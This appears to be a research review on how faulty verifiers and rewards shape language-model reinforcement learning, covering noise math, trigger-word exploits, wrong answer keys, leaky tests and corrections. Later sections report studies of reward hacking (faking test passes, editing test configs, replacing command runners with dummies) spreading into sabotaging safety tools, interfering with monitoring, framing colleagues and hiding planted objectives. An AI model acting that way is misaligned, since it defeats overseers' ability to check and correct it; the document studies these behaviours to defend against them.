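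One team inverted the rewards for 40% of questions, and the model's accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. Another team added one faulty rule to an otherwise perfect verifier, and accuracy fell below 1%. Much of the difference depends on whether the error is random or follows a pattern that the model can learn.

### Random errors and the factor J

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$ and rejects a right one with probability $b$, whatever the answer looks like. A right answer earns 1 point with probability $1-b$, and a wrong one earns 1 point with probability $a$. The difference between their average rewards is

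$$J=(1-b)-a=1-a-b$$

A perfect verifier has $J=1$. If the false positive rate $a$ is 0.1 and the false negative rate $b$ is 0.2, right answers earn 0.8 on average, wrong answers earn 0.1, and $J$ is 0.7.

Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to the same question. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If half of the answers are right, a perfect verifier gives right answers an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. With the verifier in the example, the advantages are about +0.7 and −0.7 on average. Training still moves towards right answers, but more slowly, and random errors in grading individual answers average out over many samples.

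Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for the probability $p$ that the model answers wrongly:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The last factor makes learning slow when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong. Only $J$ can change sign, so it determines whether the model improves or gets worse. When $J$ is above zero, errors die out. At zero the model drifts without improving, and below zero it gets worse until it is always wrong. Noise therefore changes how fast the model learns but not the final outcome, as long as $J$ is positive and the model sometimes finds a right answer.

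To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems, with five runs at each setting.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
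| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of $J$ predicted the direction in every row, but its size did not fully predict the outcome. The two verifiers with $J=0.3$ gave different results, and accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting right ones.

The noisy runs also had not caught up when training stopped after 1,410 steps. More compute may not close such gaps. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) gave two small models many more attempts at each question, but the accuracy gap persisted.

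The gap is permanent, even in theory, in the common set-up where training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) studied this case. Noise weakens the effect of the reward but not of the penalty, so the two balance at a lower accuracy. By the paper's formula, a model that starts with 20% of answers right and trains under a strong penalty settles at about 41% with a perfect verifier, but at 34% with the verifier in the example above. Rad and colleagues' equation also gives a lower endpoint once they add such a penalty.

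### How much random error training can absorb

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate faulty rewards comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and swapped the rewards for right and wrong answers on a random share of the questions. With 40% of questions swapped, $J$ is only 0.2, but the model's score on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, training collapsed.

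In another experiment in the same study, Lv and colleagues stopped checking answers and instead rewarded the model for using 40 phrases that often occur in good reasoning, such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined because the model kept going back over its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer. Most of the gain therefore did not require correct rewards, which makes the model's tolerance of noisy ones less impressive. Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned to reason before this training, and that the rewards mainly brought the ability out. If so, a model with less of this ability should tolerate noise less well. Llama-3.1-8B did collapse with 30% of rewards swapped, although $J$ was still 0.4, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies.

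How the errors fall within a group of answers matters as well. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and inverted test results in several arrangements. If the verifier inverts a whole group with probability $p$, every advantage $A$ in that group becomes $-A$, so the average is

$$(1-p)A+p(-A)=(1-2p)A$$

At $p=0.1$ the model still gets 80% of the clean signal. Its best validation score was 0.891, compared with 0.900 for clean training. When the verifier instead inverted the results of individual answers at the same rate, the best score was 0.864, although Lv and colleagues had expected such errors to do little harm.

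One likely reason is that GRPO magnifies an isolated verifier error. Suppose all eight answers to a question are correct and the verifier rejects one. The rejected answer gets an advantage of about −2.6, so training makes that answer less likely. If the verifier rejects all eight, their rewards are equal and they have no effect on training.

When Plesner and colleagues inverted the rewards for whole groups, average scores late in training stayed within one point of clean training at error rates up to 20%, were about two points lower at 30%, and dropped sharply at 40%. The validation set had only 90 problems, so the true loss at 20% could be almost three points. The errors were also redrawn each time a problem was repeated, so an answer wrongly rewarded on one pass would probably be rewarded correctly on the next, whereas a real verifier with a systematic flaw makes the same mistake every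 time.

### Errors that a model can learn

Researchers had seen models learn a reward's mistakes in the older method, which uses a learned reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model in place of human judgement, trained others to imitate it, and optimised language models against the imitations. The scores from the imitations kept rising, while the score from the original reward model rose and then fell. Verifiers seemed safer because they check answers instead of predicting what people would like.

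In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a verifier's mistakes follow a pattern. The models had to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An exact checker exists for such sums, so the researchers could track the models' true accuracy and the verifier's error rates throughout training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers to each. Before training, Qwen got 20.6% of answers right and OLMo 16.2%.

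The researchers added one fault at a time and then tested the trained models on 500 new questions with an exact checker.

| Fault in the verifier | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common code for displaying formulas | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
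| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, accuracy lags behind clean training but ends up close to it. In a plateau, accuracy rises but levels off too low, and in a collapse, it falls during training. "Delay" understates the result for OLMo when the verifier rejected half of its right answers, because it finished 13.5 points below clean training.

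The models adapted to systematic false negatives by avoiding whatever the verifier rejected. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to repeat certain English words that confused the language detector. Accuracy recovered in both cases, after a longer delay. But if a verifier rejects every answer on some topic, the model has no way to avoid rejection and learns nothing about that topic.

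Systematic false positives did lasting damage that could not be predicted from $J$ at the start of training. The "python" verifier never rejected a right answer, and few wrong answers contained the word at first, so its $J$ began near 1. The two random faults in the table each had a $J$ of 0.5. As the model learned to write "python" in nearly every answer, the verifier's false positive rate approached 1 and its $J$ approached zero.

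The total number of wrong answers accepted also predicted poorly how well the models would turn out. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted and placed it entirely above or entirely below the correct value. The models ended up worse, especially OLMo, even though this verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. The researchers suggest that a one-sided range pushes the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

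### Why "python" did more damage than "Certainly"

At the start of training, about a fifth of Qwen's ordinary answers were right, so they earned about 0.2 points on average. An answer containing the rewarded word always earned 1. Using the word was therefore the fastest way to raise the reward while the model still could not add decimals reliably.

The models adopted the style of answer in which the rewarded word normally appears, rather than just adding the word to their usual answers. "Certainly" is a typical opening for a helpful, step-by-step reply, so the model began with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Once nearly every answer included the word, all four answers to a question earned 1 point and had an advantage of zero, so the model stopped improving but kept the arithmetic it had learned.

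The word "Python", by contrast, led the model to write code and then make up its output. In one example the correct answer was 79.637 and the model gave −33.0534. Training had replaced step-by-step working with a method that almost never gives the right answer. Once every answer contained the word, the verifier could no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training no longer corrected the model.

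Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the **conditional advantage** of a trigger, the feature that sets off the false positive. Let $S_t$ be the set of answers that contain trigger $t$, and let $A^*(y)$ be the advantage that answer $y$ would get from a perfect verifier. Then

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

Suppose two of four answers are right, so that a perfect verifier gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The trigger's conditional advantage is +1 if it appears only in the two right answers, −1 if it appears only in the two wrong ones, and 0 if it appears in one of each.

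The other important quantity is the **initial trigger frequency**, the share of answers that contain the trigger before training. Training can only reinforce what the model sometimes produces. To see how the two quantities interact, the researchers trained 51 copies of OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers before training.

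| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True accuracy late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases associated with right answers led to plateaus whether they were common or rare, because the model learned them along with the correct working. The effect of phrases associated with wrong answers depended on how common they were. A common one, such as "reason step by", came to dominate the model's output before its arithmetic improved. That phrase comes from the instructions in the question, and the model ended up repeating the instructions over and over without answering. A rarer one, such as "let me verify", did almost no harm and disappeared as better answers without it became more common.

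Both quantities depend on the model as well as the verifier. A version of Qwen2.5 already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" in this task, so the fault that rewarded that word had no effect on it. With "Certainly", its plateau was much lower than the base models'. When the verifier rewarded "python" only 80% of the time, the models avoided a full collapse, and at 50% they stopped exploiting the fault. The qualitative pattern held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters, but all of these experiments used decimal arithmetic and faults that the researchers wrote by hand.

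### Errors that recur on particular questions

Many real errors affect only some questions but recur on every attempt at them, as when an answer key contains a wrong entry. If the key says 12 when the answer is 14, the verifier rejects every 14 and accepts every 12. The false negative rate for that question is 1, so $J$ equals $-a$, where $a$ is the share of wrong answers that are 12. The reward on that question always favors the wrong answer, even if $J$ is high on average across the dataset.

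Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answer keys made from the model's own mistakes. An earlier study had reported only a small loss in accuracy from such keys, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of its "wrong" answers were right. They removed those and trained the model on the remaining 12,769 problems with wrong keys. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was nine points lower than with correct keys, and roughly the same as when the reward checked only that it had put its answer in a box. With 10% of the keys wrong, the loss was about 1.5 points.

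Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes that people had made. In a random sample of 600 problems that ask for a database query, they found and corrected 372 faulty entries. Five models were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original sample than on the corrected one. They argue that randomly flipped rewards are a poor model of practice, because most verifiers apply fixed rules and score the same answer the same way each time.

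Weak tests for programs also give the same wrong results every time, as OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench found. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how such tests affect training, using faults already in a popular set of Python problems. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main predictions and the standards for judging them before the results existed. Five runs rewarded the model for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and five rewarded it for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. All ten runs trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 problems for 400 steps.

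The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the other runs. On problems the models had not trained on, they finished 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind. Both groups improved on those problems by about the same amount, so the original tests inflated the reward without much effect on what the models learned.

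The model also did not learn to exploit the gaps in the original tests. Programs that passed those tests but failed the larger set made up about 15% of those rewarded, and that share did not grow. Untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs, which the weak tests failed to catch. A wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a right one, so the reward does not favour the wrong one when both appear in a group. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so training did favour wrong programs.

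The models were small and the problems short. Two other small models gave similar results during training, and runs of 800 steps showed no growth in false positives, although for one of the models the test was too weak to rule out a modest rise. Zhang separately examined unseen problems whose original tests were weak. On these, Qwen did 1.6 points worse when rewarded by the original tests, but one of the other models did better.

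### How far the type of error explains the disagreement

Gupta and Joshi sort their 58 studies by whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Random errors mostly delay learning. False positives cause plateaus or collapse when the model can trigger them at will. Errors tied to particular questions, which the model cannot trigger elsewhere, either lower accuracy gradually or have little effect. This explains why inverting 40% of rewards did little damage in Lv and colleagues' experiment, while one word was enough to ruin a model in Egashira and colleagues' experiment.

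Verifiers can also have faults that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to approve answers with stock openings. By the end of training, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Wrong answer keys lowered scores by nine points, while leaky tests barely lowered them, and the sorting alone doesn't explain why. Part of the reason is that every key was wrong in the nine-point case. But the two faults also treat right answers differently. A leaky test still accepts a right program, so $J$ stays above zero on that problem unless every wrong program passes too. A wrong key rejects the right answer, so $J$ is zero or negative. Computing $J$ separately for each question therefore accounts for a difference that doesn't show in the average.

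Researchers often can't tell whether a model can exploit an error until they train the model. They can measure conditional advantage and initial frequency beforehand, but only for a trigger that someone has already thought of, and only with a verifier accurate enough to identify correct answers.

The evidence also relies heavily on one family of models, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used a Qwen model. In one of these studies, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, while Llama models gained little or got worse. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the same Qwen model could reproduce the rest for more than half of the problems, which suggests that it had seen them before. Lv and colleagues' main result uses a closely related model and the same benchmark, so the four-point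 gap they found is weaker evidence of tolerance than it seems.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the false positive rate $a$ and the false negative rate $b$ are known, a developer can correct each reward $r$ with the formula that Guerdan and colleagues used for faulty proxy labels:

$$\hat r=\frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1, and a wrong one averages 0, as with a perfect verifier. The correction also makes the reward more variable, and this variability grows as $J$ approaches zero because the formula divides by $J$.

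*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derived a correction of this kind and another that, according to Gupta and Joshi, needs only the false negative rate. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from data and gained up to 6.7 points in maths and 1.5 in coding. The correction has to be applied after GRPO has compared the answers in a group. If it were applied before, it would shift and scale every reward in the group in the same way, and GRPO's subtraction and division would cancel it.

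These formulas assume that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Zhu and Kang found that when half of the answer keys were wrong, neither a correction of this type nor several other improved algorithms did better than ordinary GRPO. All scored more than three points lower on MATH-500 than clean training did. The formula is useless against a trigger word because it gives a wrong answer containing "python" the same 1.29 points as a right answer.

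### Checking the verifier during training

A verifier's error rate on a fixed set of answers can quickly become outdated during training. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the false positive rate of a verifier that accepted near misses rose to nearly 1 within about 50 training steps. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring false positive and false negative rates on the model's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

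An early check can easily miss a rare trigger. If one answer in 1,000 contains it, a sample of 500 has only about a 39% chance of including any. Later checks are more likely to find it, because training makes a trigger that earns reward more common, but by then the model has learned it. Checks also need to compare the verifier with something more reliable, such as people, a stronger model or a more thorough set of tests.

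Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty verifiers with a perfect one during training. Using the perfect verifier once every ten steps was enough that runs which would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the model still produced the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working, so the fault remained for any later training that used only the faulty verifier.

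Developers can also train a judge to reject the tricks they have found. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42. A new search then found other tricks that fooled the improved judge between 9% and 31% of the time.

### Mending the tests and answer keys

When the fault is a wrong answer key or a weak test, developers can fix it directly. Zhang's study included a way to find weak tests before training that takes little compute. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and the study counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count predicted well which problems would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Fixing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 problems would remove about half of the false positives.

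Sixteen programs were too few to expose every weak test, however. Programs written during training exposed weak tests for 74 more problems that the audit had passed as clean. The audit also can't find mistakes that the larger set of tests misses.

New tests can introduce their own errors. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and confirmed that 48% were wrong. Many of the others had failed because the larger set contained faulty tests, invalid inputs or conventions that were not in the problem statement. Language models cannot yet write repair tests reliably. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of coding tasks in which 62% of the repair tests written by a language model wrongly rejected the known correct solution, replacing false positives with false negatives.

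## Experiments on how far a rewarded fault spreads and what limits it

The experiments with trigger words measured delay, plateau and collapse on the task that the faulty reward covered. Such a reward might also change a model's behaviour on tasks it did not cover. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier signs of this. In one study, models that had learned to exploit easy tasks were more likely to exploit harder ones, and some tampered with their own reward without being trained to. In another, examples of low-stakes cheating led models to cheat in new settings and sometimes to misbehave in other ways. When narrow training produces broad misbehaviour, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

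### Anthropic's coding experiment

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which used coding environments from the company's real training. Each environment gives the model a programming task and rewards it for passing tests. A program could pass the tests without solving the task by returning an object that counts as equal to any value, quitting before a test could fail, or changing the file that configures the tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with the same three exploits.

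Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) mention in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* that Anthropic reportedly struggled to get Claude to find exploits unaided. The researchers therefore described the exploits to the model, either in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents such as invented news articles and blog posts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded any program that passed, and the model learned to use the exploits.

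The researchers next tested the model for six kinds of behaviour that training had never rewarded, including pretending to share its developers' aims, sabotaging safety research, cooperating with people with harmful purposes, interfering with a monitoring system and framing a colleague. Yudelson and Ivanov report that the model that had learned to hack showed strong misalignment in all the tests. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when the researchers asked this model to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

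Anthropic then tried ordinary training on human feedback. The model behaved well in chat afterwards but stayed misaligned in programming tasks. The likely reason is that this training used chat questions, so the model could score well without changing how it acted when given a code repository and tools. More varied safety training did work, which supports this explanation. The chat questions were an incomplete specification of good behaviour because they left out the tasks where the problem had started.

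### Whether the model has to learn the exploits first

One objection is that the researchers used documents to teach the model about the exploits before rewarding it for using them. If the documents also led the model to associate reward hacking with malicious AI, the spread could come from that association, and a model that discovered the same exploits by itself might not change in other ways.

Anthropic reported that the documents alone, before any reward, did not raise the model's misalignment scores. Golechha and colleagues found that the documents did raise the scores in two of four open models. But the fault can spread without them. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and described the exploits only in the prompt. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to.

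Golechha and colleagues got consistent hacking but much less consistent misalignment. Some of their runs appear below.

| Model | Source of knowledge about exploits | Average over six tests | Framed a colleague | Interfered with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
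| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Both | 14.8% | 71% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, run 2 | Both | 2.3% | 0% | 14% |

The effect was narrower than it looks from the averages. In the first Olmo 7B run with documents, the test about framing a colleague contributed 10.8 points of the 12.8-point average, and the other five tests averaged 2.4%. With both sources of knowledge, the largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, became significantly less misaligned. Golechha and colleagues had replaced the original graders because they sometimes counted gibberish or confusion from small models as misalignment.

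Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of exploitable coding environments, without giving them documents or hints. Both models found exploits on their own. GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. Both models also tried to hack more often in unfamiliar environments. But they scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with monitoring, as it had before training.

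Both models can become emergently misaligned, as they did after supervised training on insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents may present reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character, whereas their own models learned separate tricks. They also concede that their training may have been too weak or too focused on software tasks. The comparison with Anthropic's work can't show which explanation is right, because the models and environments differed as well as how the models were taught. Anthropic's follow-up of August 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* by Qi, Wright and colleagues, found that a model trained on many exploitable environments misbehaved where there was a clear grader to satisfy but appeared aligned elsewhere.

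Even if prior teaching matters, real models may get it too. Golechha and colleagues point out that documents about reward hacking could easily enter the text used for early training, and may already have done so. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez found that a model could learn to hack from supervised training data in which only 1% of examples contained hacking. Later reinforcement learning amplified the hacking and spread it beyond the original task. The objection therefore doesn't make the experiment unrealistic, but the rates do depend on the text the model had been trained on.

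### Permitting the exploit during training

Developers may be unable to find every fault in a reward, or may lack the resources to correct it. Inoculation prompting leaves the fault in place and changes the prompt instead. Developers use the prompt to request or allow the unwanted behaviour during training, then remove that instruction afterwards.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the method in *Inoculation Prompting* by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, often still in capitals.

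Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. In a choice between two options, the gap between the model's underlying scores for them is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first option. Suppose a model answers in Spanish 1% of the time, and training raises this to 99%. The gap has to move by 9.2. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 95%, the gap only has to move by about 1.7, and a smaller change leaves less to carry over to prompts without the instruction.

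An instruction worked only if it described the habit. In an experiment on insecure code, a near-identical instruction that didn't mention the errors in the code gave no protection. Tan and colleagues also found that an instruction that relied on an invented fact worked only after the model had learned that fact. The instruction's meaning may not explain all of the benefit, however, as *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites research that attributes part of it to having any fixed prompt during training.

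Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on four kinds of faulty training data. They measured how strongly each candidate instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training and how well it prevented that behaviour after training. The last column gives the correlation between the two.

| Task | Fault in the training examples | Added instruction, in short | Correlation |
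|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | Programs hard-code the answer to the visible test | Pass this test and fail on other inputs | 0.57 |
| Restaurant reviews | Reviews that mention ambience always have high scores | Give such reviews a higher score | 0.90 |
| Greatest common divisors | The user is always right, so the model learns to agree | Behave as if the user's answer is correct | 0.57 |
| Online arguments | Replies are persuasive but toxic | Write a mean reply | 0.69 |

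Developers can therefore screen instructions by trying them on the model before training it. This screening failed for one model, Qwen-2-7B, because none of the instructions made it hack before training. Inoculation still worked on this model. Although every program in the training data was a hack, the model solved more problems after training with two of the four instructions than it had before. Wichers and colleagues think it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from those programs.

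The method has drawbacks. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" removed much of the benefit. Most of the instructions that reduced flattery also slightly lowered accuracy on the divisor problems. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss on the main tasks with data that lacked the fault, but models trained on the online arguments became worse at following instructions. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 was worse at learning to use capitals when the prompt asked for Spanish.

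Reinforcement learning changes the effect to expect from inoculation. In Anthropic's experiment, a model whose prompt permitted the exploits still learned to hack, but its misbehaviour did not spread. Jose and Stastny reproduced this with Llama. In one prompt, they told the model that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case, and the inoculated models scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit with Olmo 7B, though they ran each prompt only once.

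Permission may help because a model that cheats with permission need not learn to disregard its developers' wishes. By the same reasoning, forbidding the exploit while still rewarding it should make the spread worse, and The Decoder reports that strict bans had this effect at Anthropic. But Yudelson and Ivanov tried an emphatic ban midway through training and saw almost no change in misalignment. The models briefly hacked less, then returned to hacking without mentioning the ban in their reasoning.

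Permission to hack also seems to limit misalignment better when it is given in the prompt than when it is taught in earlier training. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in training environments. The model's answers then favoured hacking, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to hack without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between hacking and misbehaviour.

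Models taught a rule against hacking can still learn to hack when hacking is rewarded. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found this after training gpt-oss-20b on a written constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation, then rewarding exploits in coding tasks. Under these rewards, the original model's hack rate rose from 3% to 38% on problems that no program could pass without cheating. The constitution training still had some effect, since the models that received it hacked less than the original model on text tasks unlike the coding ones.

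### When the behaviour comes back

A model can retain a misbehaviour that it rarely shows under ordinary prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models gave misaligned answers 11% of the time without inoculation and 2% with it, but the inoculated models' rate rose to 13% under some test prompts. The same models had trained on data that could lead them to identify as Adolf Hitler. They never did so under ordinary prompts, but did 90% of the time when the prompt included the inoculation instruction again.

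A prompt that triggers the behaviour may not look much like the original instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested two behaviours in two sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that prompts brought the behaviour back more strongly when they put the model into an internal state close to the one from training. Similarity of wording was a weaker predictor. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* also cites a finding that sentences shaped like the instruction can trigger misalignment even when they mean the opposite. A developer who tests only suspicious-looking prompts could miss these triggers.

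Inoculation does not reliably stop hacking itself in reinforcement learning. In coding experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models hacked between 23% and 45% of the time, depending on the system prompt, with wide variation between runs. Without inoculation, the rate reached 49.8% under the prompt used in training. Anthropic nevertheless used inoculation when training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*.

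### Generating under one prompt and training under another

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training examples, so an inoculation prompt that permits exploits leads it to produce more of them, and the faulty reward then reinforces them. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, avoids this by using two prompts.

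Suppose a model is rewarded according to how its programs score on a set of weak tests. It writes the programs under an instruction never to hard-code test answers. After the programs are scored, but before the model is updated, the developer replaces that instruction with one that says to do anything to pass. The model is then trained as if it had written the programs under the second instruction. The first instruction reduces the number of exploits that can be rewarded. If an exploit is rewarded anyway, the model learns to associate it with having permission. Honest programs are also rewarded under the permissive instruction, so the model learns to write them even when it is allowed to cheat.

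The researchers report that the method reduced four kinds of misbehaviour: writing poor chat answers that fit the scoring criteria, special-casing code to pass incorrect tests, overwriting the function that evaluates the code, and flattering users. In the chat experiment, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request, and the researchers trained it on the ones that scored highest on an easily gamed measure. Using the same prompt for writing and training increased gaming, whether the prompt encouraged exploits, discouraged them or didn't mention them. Swapping the method's writing and training prompts could produce a reward hacker even when the labels were perfect.

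A general instruction to overfit to the scoring criteria worked better than one that named the exact trick. This is useful because a developer may suspect a reward is weak without knowing how a model will exploit it.

Recontextualization can increase deception when the reward is already good. In an early experiment, the reward relied on a lie detector that caught 95% of lies. Ordinary training left 4.4% of answers deceptive, compared with 6.0% under recontextualization. With a detector that caught only 70% of lies, recontextualization did better than ordinary training, but the researchers later found that random prompts gave similar results. The mismatch between prompts had caused the algorithm to ignore many answers, which limited how much the model changed, so the meaning of the prompts did not explain the gain. The conference paper's four results do not include this experiment.

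Models trained this way also followed general instructions slightly less well in some settings, which makes sense because the method trains a model on many honest answers to prompts that asked for dishonest ones. The method also makes it harder to get the model to misbehave on request, which could hinder developers who want help finding exploits in a coding environment. It is still unclear whether the method keeps working over very long training runs.

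### Auditing a model with planted biases

Both remedies require someone to suspect a fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could uncover one. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the first stage of training gave the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and a tendency to act on them, and the second taught it to hide them. One belief was that reward models rate recipes more highly if they contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Another was that reward models penalise a particular feature of the programming language Kotlin.

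*Diff Mining* also examines this model, comparing its scores for possible next word-pieces before and after fine-tuning. "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI" stood out, and "AI" pointed to the theme connecting the biases. The comparison requires a version of the model from before the fine-tuning, which an outsider testing a finished product may not have.

Because the 52 biases were planted, researchers can count how many of them an auditing method finds, whereas nobody has a complete list of the faults in an ordinary model. But the planted beliefs may be unusually easy to find, because each has a distinctive subject that came up repeatedly in training. If a reward slightly favours confident answers, auditors have no distinctive word like "chocolate" to search for. Some natural faults do leave a visible trace, such as the creature words that spread through OpenAI's models.

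Planted exploits let researchers compare a model that learned to hack with one trained on repaired tasks, and so establish that hacking can change behaviour elsewhere. They can't show how often this happens in ordinary training. By the end of Jose and Stastny's experiment, the models that had learned to hack were doing so on nearly every problem, while a real training run may reward exploits in only a few of its environments. To measure the effect of a fault that nobody planted, a developer would have to repair the affected environments, repeat the training and run the same tests on both models.

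## Field studies of prediction systems in use

Hospitals and health services use prediction systems to decide who gets scarce care. A field study examines such a system in use, through records of what it predicted and what happened to the patients afterwards. Researchers first have to establish that the system has a fault, whereas in a training experiment they plant one and measure its effects. The faults in two medical scores had different causes. An American risk score predicted spending when hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients, and a British score for allocating donated livers counted only the first five years of survival.

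### A risk score that predicted spending

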